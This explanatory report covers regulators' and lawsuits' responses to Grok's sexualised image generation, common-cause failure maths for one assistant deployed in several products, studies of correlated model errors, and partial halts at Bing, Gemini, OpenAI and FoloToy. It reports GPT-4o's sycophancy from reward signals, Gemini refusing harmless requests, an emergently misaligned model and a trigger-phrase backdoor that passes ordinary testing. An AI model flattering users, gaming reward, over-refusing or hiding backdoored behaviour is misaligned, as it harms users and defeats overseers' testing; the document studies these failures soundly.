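Ofcom researchers audited X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. As of its last update, on October 14, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, and the company fixed this. Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It then set aside the child-protection part of its case, without a finding, to focus on whether X had protected people from illegal content.

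Ofcom has not yet reached even a provisional decision on that question. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. It planned another update before the end of 2026.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that officials will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network in the EU. This includes whether X produced a risk assessment before the rollout, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. The case therefore covers how X decided to expand Grok as well as what it did after the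 incident.

The Commission opened its investigation because the risks "seem to have materialised", according to a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026), but it had not yet reached a verdict. Vergnolle, writing on December 3, still treated the case as undecided. She had read the three annual risk reports that X has produced under EU law and found that none assessed Grok, although it was built into the network. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. If her reading is right, X never formally assessed the risks of joining an image generator to a public feed.

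The Commission's separate €120 million fine against X concerned, among other things, the network's blue check marks, Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. The EU has since banned "nudification" apps, effective December 2026.

Privacy law applied to the app more easily, because it covers anyone who processes a person's data, whether or not the result appears on a social network. In February, Britain's privacy regulator opened investigations into X and xAI that cover both Grok's development and its use. Ireland's data protection authority opened one the same month. Canada's privacy commissioner had finished an investigation by June and concluded that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. In France, where prosecutors were already investigating X, police searched the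 company's Paris offices in February. The prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend.

### The lawsuits

People whose photographs Grok had altered sued first. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York on January 15 over fake images of her, including one made from a childhood photograph. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March and asked for an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such material, which would have amounted to a partial halt in every product where Grok was available. The city of Baltimore filed a consumer-protection case the same month, and in June the British MP Jess Asato sued over sexualised images of herself.

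Virginia and Oregon followed on November 23 with similar cases under their own consumer laws. Virginia argues that the weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". It points to xAI's marketing of a "spicy mode", and to published instructions for Grok to assume good intent and not to treat words such as "girl" as a sign that someone was under age. It also calls X's January statements about its restrictions misleading, because users could still make the same images in the app and on the website. On that theory, a company that fixes a problem in one product but speaks as if it had fixed it everywhere may owe a penalty. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, along with any profits from the conduct.

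New Mexico sued on December 1, in the first of the three state suits to name Musk personally. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) describes an 83-page complaint, filed in Santa Fe, which alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children from New Mexico without their consent. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* that the case, like the other two, rests on consumer law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state is asking for $5,000 for each wilful breach of its Unfair Practices Act, the surrender of profits, and a permanent ban on the practices it calls deceptive and unfair.

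All three state cases are at the complaint stage, and no court has ruled on their allegations. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the companies that Grok was prone to producing abuse material. This could matter a good deal for launch decisions, but the state's press release does not date the warnings. If they came before December 2025, xAI would have given the editing tool to everyone on X after its own staff had described the danger. If they came in January, they are relevant instead to the decisions to leave the app open and release Imagine 1.0.

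## How far a failure in one product predicts failure in the others

After both Grok episodes, people argued about whether a failure on X was evidence about Grok in a car or on a military network, but nobody quantified how strong that evidence was. Nuclear engineers have a method for estimating the probability of a common-cause failure, in which one problem disables several machines at once. For example, a nuclear plant keeps several emergency diesel generators in case it loses outside power, but a bad delivery of fuel or a mistake in the maintenance manual can stop all of them. The same method works for an assistant that runs in several products, although the engineers' data do not apply to it.

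### The beta-factor model

The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β (beta) of each component's failures comes from causes that affect every component, and the rest from causes that affect that component alone. For illustration, suppose an assistant runs in a social media feed and in a car, each product has a 1% chance of an incident in any month, and β is 0.1.

The chance that a common cause occurs in a given month is 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%. Each product also has a 0.9% chance of failing for a reason of its own, so the chance that both do so in the same month is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total chance that both products fail is therefore about 0.108%. If their failures were independent, it would be 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Sharing a tenth of the causes makes a double failure about eleven times as likely.

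If the feed fails, the chance that the car fails in the same month rises from 1% to about 11% (0.108% divided by 1%). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) uses an equivalent formula for a pair of components.

Almost all of that 11% comes from β. If β were 0.5, the car's chance of failure would rise to about 50%, and if β were 0.01, to only about 2%. The original failure rate hardly matters. If each product had only a 0.01% chance of failing each month, a failure in the feed would still raise the car's chance to about 10%, a thousandfold increase. A good safety record before the incident is therefore a poor argument for launching in the car. The company needs evidence about how many of the assistant's faults the two products share.

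### Ten products instead of two

Suppose the assistant runs in ten products, each with a 1% chance of failing in a month. The average is 0.1 failures a month whether or not the products share causes of failure, so the danger of shared causes is easy to miss.

| In one month | Independent failures | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 8.7% |
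| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in a hundred billion billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of further failures once one product has failed | 0.09 | About 1 |

With shared causes, the company has slightly fewer months with any incident, because some failures happen together. A manager who tracks only the number of incidents would see no problem. After one failure, the other nine products will probably be fine about nine times in ten, and all nine will fail about one time in ten, so the company should not read the last row as a forecast of one more failure.

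The beta-factor model is crude for so many products, because it assumes that a common cause hits either all of them or only one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that nuclear risk studies mostly use more flexible models. One of these, the alpha-factor model, gives a separate share to failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If Q is one product's total chance of failing and α_k is the share of failure events that involve k products, the chance that one particular set of k products out of m fails together is

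α_k × Q ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1),

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of that size that include any given product.

Suppose there are three products, again with Q at 1%, and that 90% of each product's failures involve it alone, 7% involve one other product and 3% involve all three. If the feed fails, the car has about a 7% chance of also failing, and there is about a 3% chance that both other products fail. Under the beta-factor model with β at 0.1, both figures would be about 10%.

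Even this model assumes that every pair of products is equally likely to fail together. This assumption is reasonable for identical generators but not for assistants. Grok's public account and private chat tab on X probably have more in common with each other than with Grok in a Tesla. A company would do better to group its products by what they share, such as a model version, a search tool or an output filter, and estimate a separate β for each group.

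### How the cause changes the estimate

β is an average over many kinds of fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that such averages can be too high or too low for any particular cause, so a company that learns something about the cause should update its estimate. It needs two probabilities: the chance s that the cause lies in a shared layer, and the chance t that a fault in that layer would also appear in the car. If the car's ordinary risk is 1%, its new risk is

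s × t + (1 − s) × 1%.

The beta-factor model sets t at 100%. This is often too pessimistic, because the car may lack whatever triggered the fault or may have a filter that catches it. The example below sets t at 50%.

Suppose engineers replay the posts that set off the incident to the model alone, without the feed's instructions. Assume the model fails this test 90% of the time if the fault is in the model, and 5% of the time if the fault is in the feed's own code. Out of 1,000 incidents, 100 would come from the model, and it would fail in 90 of them. The other 900 would come from the feed, and the model would fail in 45 of those. A failed test therefore raises the chance of a shared cause from 10% to 90 in 135, or 67%, while a passed test lowers it to 10 in 865, or about 1%.

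| What the engineers know (illustrative numbers) | Chance that the cause is shared | Chance that a shared fault appears in the car | Car's risk this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| The model passes the replay test | 1% | 50% | 1.6% |
| The model fails the replay test | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| The fault is certainly in the feed's code | 0% | – | 1% |
| The fault is certainly in the shared model | 100% | 50% | 50% |
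| The same, but the car has a filter that stops four-fifths of such failures | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A single good test can move the estimate from 6% to either 1.6% or 34%, a far bigger change than most arguments about the incident could justify. The last row shows that a shared fault doesn't have to rule out a launch if the car has a strong safeguard of its own.

How far one failure predicts others depends on how broadly the engineers define its cause. In one case that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes, a generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had jammed the rods that control its fuel. Nobody had painted the other generator recently, but the regulator concluded that the problem wasn't limited to one machine. Staff were supposed to check that a generator still worked after any maintenance, and they had not done so. They could miss the same check on the other generator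 after work that didn't involve paint.

The agency applied similar reasoning to a generator that leaked oil because someone had left a plastic shipping plug where a metal cap belonged. The other four generators had metal caps, but the plant bought and inspected parts for all five in the same way. If an emergency manual is missing a page, the agency expects the plant to replace the page and review how it controls its procedures.

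xAI's explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts, that an update had restored three lines of old instructions, is a cause of the narrow kind, like the paint. A broader version would be that a change to Grok's live instructions reached the public without a test capable of catching the problem. The car might never receive those three lines and still share the broader cause, if its instructions go through the same checks.

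Almost any failure can seem to share a cause with other products if the cause is described vaguely enough. If the stated cause is that "the company was careless," every incident would justify stopping every launch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission guards against this by requiring a "coupling factor," a specific way for the same cause to reach another component. A company could meet a similar standard by naming the check that failed and finding out which other launches relied on it.

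The agency also does not treat a successful test of the other generators as proof that they were never at risk. Even after one failure, the others will usually work, so a successful test is the expected result whether or not they share the cause. But the agency designed this rule for judging, after the event, how serious a plant's lapse was. If it gave full credit for every machine that worked, no lapse short of a damaged reactor core would count as risky. A company deciding whether to launch has a different purpose and should take passed tests into account, giving more weight to those that were more likely to catch the fault.

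### How many clean tests are enough

If an assistant fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. After n independent, representative tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is about 1% after 300 conversations without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

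If the assistant in the car has a million conversations a month, a failure rate just below 0.1% could still mean up to 1,000 bad replies a month. Keeping the monthly chance of even one bad reply below 1% would require a failure rate below one in 100 million, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300 million tests without a failure. A company doesn't need to meet that standard, because few bad replies become public incidents. But it cannot show by testing alone that an assistant in wide use will have no incidents.

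The rule's two conditions are also hard to meet. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than ten tests. Conversations typed by adult employees at their desks don't represent those of a child talking in the back seat of a car. Even a random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 5% chance of including no one from a group that makes up one in 1,000 users.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* applies the same arithmetic to training data. If a rare group is missing from the data that several models share, all of them may fail that group, because nothing in the data distinguishes it. Retraining on the same data from a new random starting point does not solve the problem, since the examples are still missing. The result comes from simple two-class classifiers, but it suggests that a company should not assume a new version of its model will avoid the old version's failures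 if the training data have barely changed.

Tests for a known fault need far fewer trials. If a certain hostile thread makes a faulty model fail at least one time in five, fifteen replays without a failure are enough to rule out the fault with about 95% confidence. A company can therefore check within a day whether the same failure recurs, but ruling out other failures caused by the same weakness takes much longer.

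### Different programs and models that fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Software engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote among their programs would almost always be right. To test this, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran every version on a million simulated inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The students shared no code, but they did share a specification and a problem in which some parts were harder than others.

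Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to some 12,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed.

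These percentages cover only cases where both models failed, so they don't estimate β, which concerns how often the second fails at all. But some of the pairs show how much a shared origin can matter. One of Meta's vision models and its related text model gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so in more than 99% of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who picks models from two different companies may therefore not get independent ones.

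They also examined the common practice of using one model to grade another. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A company that uses its own model to review the car assistant's replies is therefore likely to miss some of the most important faults.

Asking many models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share errors, since models with little else in common can choose the same plausible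 wrong option.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to forecast 568 events instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall in perfect step. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any special weakness. The figure is good evidence that the three models often make errors on the same events, but it exaggerates how far those errors have a common cause.

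The overlap in models' errors looks smaller when the measure corrects for chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 703 pairs of 38 models. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts many times and used a file-compression program to measure how far two models' texts shared patterns of wording and order. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose texts shared the most patterns and 0.086 for those that shared the fewest. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference to the score.

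The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning, but it ran in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou argue that a fair comparison should cover a system's whole configuration, including its instructions, memory and tools, but they tested the models without any of these. Those are the parts that differ between an assistant in a feed and one in a car.

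Algorithmic monoculture is widespread reliance on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate available. In the paper's model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants. If each firm makes its own ranking, the second firm gets a new assessment of the remaining applicants, but if both use the same ranking, it takes the next name on the list. Under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still end up with worse hires than if neither had adopted it.

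A feed and a car don't compete for applicants, so the theorem does not show that sharing a model makes either product worse. It is more relevant to safety reviews, where someone who has already approved a launch may add little by checking it again, and a less skilled but independent tester may find more problems.

### Models built from the same base

Bommasani and his co-authors studied a case closer to one assistant in many products, because some of their models were built on the same base. They measured how often every system failed the same person and divided that by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the example of the feed and the car, that ratio is 0.108% divided by 0.01%, or about 11.

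In one study, researchers first trained simple models on German credit records and US census data. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from different records of the same kind. Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people, although both kinds of set had almost identical overall accuracy. Measuring each model's accuracy would therefore not have revealed the shared failures.

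In one experiment, models had to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities in one task and necklaces in another. To the researchers' surprise, models built on the same base, a large image model called CLIP, failed the same people across the two tasks less often than models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The researchers suggested that CLIP's much broader training had kept the models from picking up quirks of the small collection. In this case, a good shared base may have removed some of the faults the models would otherwise have shared.

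When the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, failures overlapped more than when they retrained the whole model. They found the same in four tasks using the language model RoBERTa, where they compared failures by gender because the tasks had no individuals in common. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged gave about as much overlap as retraining all of them. The proportion of weights two products have in common is therefore a poor guide to β.

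A car assistant that runs the same weights as the one in the feed, with only the instructions changed, resembles the least adapted of these models. That suggests a fairly high β, but the comparison is loose. The models were small, each sorted images or short texts for its own task, and none could hold a conversation or follow a system prompt.

### One model in different settings

Experiments on narrow training give more direct evidence that a fault in one model can appear in unrelated settings. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. When they asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never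 did.

The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something broader than a coding habit, based on whether the code helped or deceived the user. Training a model to be provocative in a public feed could therefore also change how it behaves in an office product that uses the same retrained weights.

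Betley's team also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. This version gave hostile answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present, and otherwise seemed normal. A model can therefore pass every test in the car despite a fault in the shared weights, because the car's testers never use the trigger. Training on insecure code also had a much weaker effect on other answers in several other models, so the 20% figure is not a general estimate of how far bad training spreads.

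These experiments compare a model before and after training, across different kinds of question, but not finished products with their own instructions, filters and users. The audit of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and through the API did compare products built on one model family, and found large differences in average behaviour. But averages don't show how often two products fail on the same prompts. Two products that each fail on 5% of prompts could fail on exactly the same 5% or on entirely different prompts.

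None of these studies measures β for an assistant that runs in several products. Companies could measure at least part of it by giving the same 10,000 prompts to the assistant in the feed and in the car, and recording which prompts each one failed on. Suppose each failed on 100. If the failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on about one of the same prompts. If both failed on 40 of the same prompts, a failure in the feed would mean a 40% chance of failure in the car on the same prompt. Engineers could then change one layer at a time, for example by giving the car's model the feed's instructions, to see how much of the overlap each layer causes.

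Outsiders can run part of this test on public products, but they usually cannot swap the layers or access an agency's internal network. Even a company's own engineers would measure bad replies to a fixed list of prompts, but the monthly chance of an incident also depends on what millions of users ask and whether anyone publishes the answer.

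## Bing, Gemini, GPT-4o and a talking toy: four partial halts

Companies usually have to decide what to stop before anyone has measured how much two products' failures overlap. In four incidents between 2023 and 2025, the company involved stopped only part of its service. Microsoft shortened conversations with its Bing chatbot, Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people, and OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o. OpenAI later cut off a toymaker whose teddy bear had talked to testers about sex.

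### Bing's long conversations, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, in early February 2023. Within about two weeks, more than a million people from a waiting list had access. Some found that the chatbot could turn aggressive or get stuck in a loop, as Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes. Researchers and journalists also got it to reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

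In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft linked the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions. A long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person typing. Microsoft expected few people to see this because it took a lot of prompting. Both causes concern how the model handles text, so the explanation did not tie the fault to one website or app. Microsoft did not mention an instruction to match people's tone, like the one xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

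On February 17 Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply, and each person to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. The five-turn limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed problems. The daily limit was less useful, since someone who held many short conversations would never reach that length.

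Microsoft began to relax the limits four days later, and launched the chatbot in new places while it did so.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | – |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | – |
| February 22 | 6 | 60 | Bing and Edge phone apps, and Skype |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | – |
| February 28 | 6 | 100 | Windows 11 taskbar |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | – |
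| By March 31 | 20 | 200 | – |

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes a Microsoft post on the first increase. BetaNews' *The new AI-powered Bing preview arrives on iOS and Android today* dates the increase to one day before the phone launch. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) report the later figures from Microsoft executives' posts.

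The phone apps and the taskbar gave people new places to chat with Bing but did not immediately give many more people access. More than half a billion people a month used the Windows search box, according to Microsoft's *Introducing a big update to Windows 11 making the everyday easier* (2023). But only those already in the preview could chat with Bing there, as Fortune (2023) noted in an article calling the chatbot "sometimes creepy".

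Five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft launched Bing in Skype, where it also reached people who had never signed up to test it. A member of the preview could add Bing to a group of friends or relatives, and everyone in the group could see its answers, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. The chatbot was known to copy the tone of the person it was talking to, and it was now taking part in group conversations.

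By the end of March, Microsoft had raised the limit to 20 turns, past the 15 questions at which it had first noticed problems. Long conversations had taken about six weeks to return in full. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who announced the March 8 increase, credited steady engineering progress but gave no figures on how often the old behaviour still appeared. Raising the limit in steps was a reasonable way to check for it, because a fault that returned at ten turns would have reached people only in the last few turns of a conversation, and Microsoft could have lowered the limit again.

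Microsoft ended the waiting list on May 4, 2023, and renamed the chatbot Microsoft Copilot on November 15 (Microsoft, 2023). After years of offering separate Copilot apps for consumers and businesses, it has begun to combine them into one, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026). Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced further additions in November 2026, including features called Autopilot and Code. The more the consumer and business apps share, the harder it may become to limit the assistant at home without also limiting it at work.

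### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added an image generator to its Gemini app, formerly called Bard, in early February 2024. Within three weeks the generator had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped the app from making any pictures of people on February 22 (Android Central, *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*) but left the rest of it running.

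Raghavan (2024), the executive in charge of Google Search, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, such as a picture of a particular historical group. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

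Google tried to correct for a fault common in earlier image generators and produced the opposite fault. The feature would have passed a test that checked only whether its pictures showed enough variety. Testers also needed to include requests where variety would be wrong.

Raghavan described the app as separate from Search, Google's underlying AI models and its other products. xAI made a similar argument about Grok's X account a year later. Google's argument was easier to believe because the company had deliberately tuned this feature to vary the people in its pictures, and the embarrassing pictures showed that variety. It is less clear whether the excessive caution was also specific to this feature. Raghavan did not explain what had changed in the model during those three weeks, or whether the same change could affect other products.

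Google went ahead with Gemini's other launches. In May 2024 it gave paying users of the app a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and began to show summaries written by a Gemini model above the results of US searches. The summaries made Search less separate from Gemini than it had been in February, when Raghavan advised people to rely on Search for news and disputed subjects because separate systems supplied its results.

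Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again in late August 2024, about six months after switching the feature off. It used a newer image model, Imagen 3, and started with paying subscribers who used the app in English. Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before any return, but this was only a partial restart condition because he did not say what tests the feature would have to pass.

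The feature has since grown into a general picture editor. On August 26, 2025, Google released a new image model that could combine photographs and keep a character's appearance consistent across pictures. It arrived at the same time in the Gemini app and on AI Studio and Vertex AI, through which other developers use Google's models (Raisinghani, 2025, *Tips for getting the best image generation and editing*). Switching off one feature in the Gemini app would not have contained a serious fault in that model.

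### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

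The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People often prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

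A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI similarly found that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

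Before launching the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users to compare it with the old version (an A/B test). The model generally did well on the fixed questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The company trusted the users' reaction over its testers' unease and launched the model.

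The A/B test was particularly unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just used to train the model. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery would raise its score. The expert testers' vague complaint was better evidence because they judged the replies by something other than whether they enjoyed them.

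By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It did not stop its other launches, and that same Monday it began adding product recommendations with shop links to ChatGPT's search results. The rollback reached users at about the same time, which mattered because a model that tells people what they want to hear gives poor shopping advice.

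OpenAI began work on new fixes and did not say when the withdrawn version would return. Its first explanation, dated April 29 in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), was mainly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison found this "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account of May 2, which reminded him of the reports that good engineers write after a service breaks down.

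In that second account, OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It would do so even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider letting volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

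Under that rule, the unease of a few testers could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI did not say how strong such unease had to be, or name anyone who could insist on a delay. The promise applies to faults that OpenAI finds in a model before releasing it, and does not require the company to hold back a product because another one has failed in public.

Withdrawing a model that people like can be hard. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that within about three days the company announced it would bring the models back, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. The April rollback had been easier partly because users got back a version they had been using a week earlier.

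### FoloToy's Kumma bear, November 2025

GPT-4o also powered Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other chatbot toys and published its results on November 13, 2025. The makers marketed the toys for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

Kumma did by far the worst. *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker* (Landymore) reports that the bear told testers where to find matches and how to light one, then advised blowing it out "like a birthday candle". It also discussed sexual fetishes and asked which would be the most fun to explore. Some of these conversations lasted more than ten minutes (Combs, 2025). PIRG's testers raised the first sexual topic themselves, so the test did not show that the bear would do so with a child. But Kumma then added sexual ideas they had not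 mentioned, and a child might well ask about matches.

It is unclear how much the model was at fault. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that the toys' safeguards varied in effectiveness and sometimes broke down entirely. Several toymakers told PIRG that they used models from OpenAI or other leading companies. If Kumma behaved much worse than toys built on similar models, the most likely reason is that FoloToy had added weaker instructions or filters. But GPT-4o still produced this kind of talk once those safeguards failed, and OpenAI had supplied it for a toy that was supposed to be safe for small children.

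OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the company had broken OpenAI's rules. PIRG announced the suspension on November 14, one day after its report, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its toys and began a safety audit. The other toys PIRG had tested stayed on the market, and other toymakers kept their access to OpenAI's models.

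FoloToy's halt lasted about ten days. On November 25, Singapore time, FoloToy announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review", according to MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. It said it had improved its filters for children and updated the safety rules on the servers that run the toys. R.J. Cross, who helped write PIRG's report, told Futurism that a week seemed short, but that what mattered was whether the toys now worked as they should. FoloToy's announcement gave no results showing whether they did.

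Reports differ on which model the bear used after its return. AFP found that FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. KnowTechie reported that customers could again choose OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5.1, on FoloToy's web portal. This suggested that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, although neither company had confirmed it. Both reports could be true if Coze was the default and the portal offered alternatives.

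OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own computers and supplies the replies over the internet, so it could stop serving FoloToy within a day without affecting other customers or recalling any bears. But a toymaker that can choose among models can switch to another supplier. OpenAI could decide whether Kumma used GPT-4o, but not whether FoloToy sold a talking bear to children or how well the next model would behave in it.

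A supplier also has to find out that something is wrong. OpenAI acted after a consumer group bought and tested the toy. In December its staff were trying to find out whether a second toymaker, Alilo, was using OpenAI's models at all, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Futurism describes a later report in which PIRG argued that the leading AI companies do little to check how paying developers use their models. As a result, toymakers can put models meant only for adults into products for children.

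Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on a much larger toy project with Mattel, the maker of Barbie and Hot Wheels. They had announced the partnership in the summer of 2025. The first products would not be for children under 13, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). By mid-December Mattel had announced a delay to the first toy. Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) credits warnings from experts and campaigners, including Fairplay, and urges Mattel to make the delay permanent. As a campaign group, Fairplay has an obvious interest in that explanation, and Mattel may have had other reasons.

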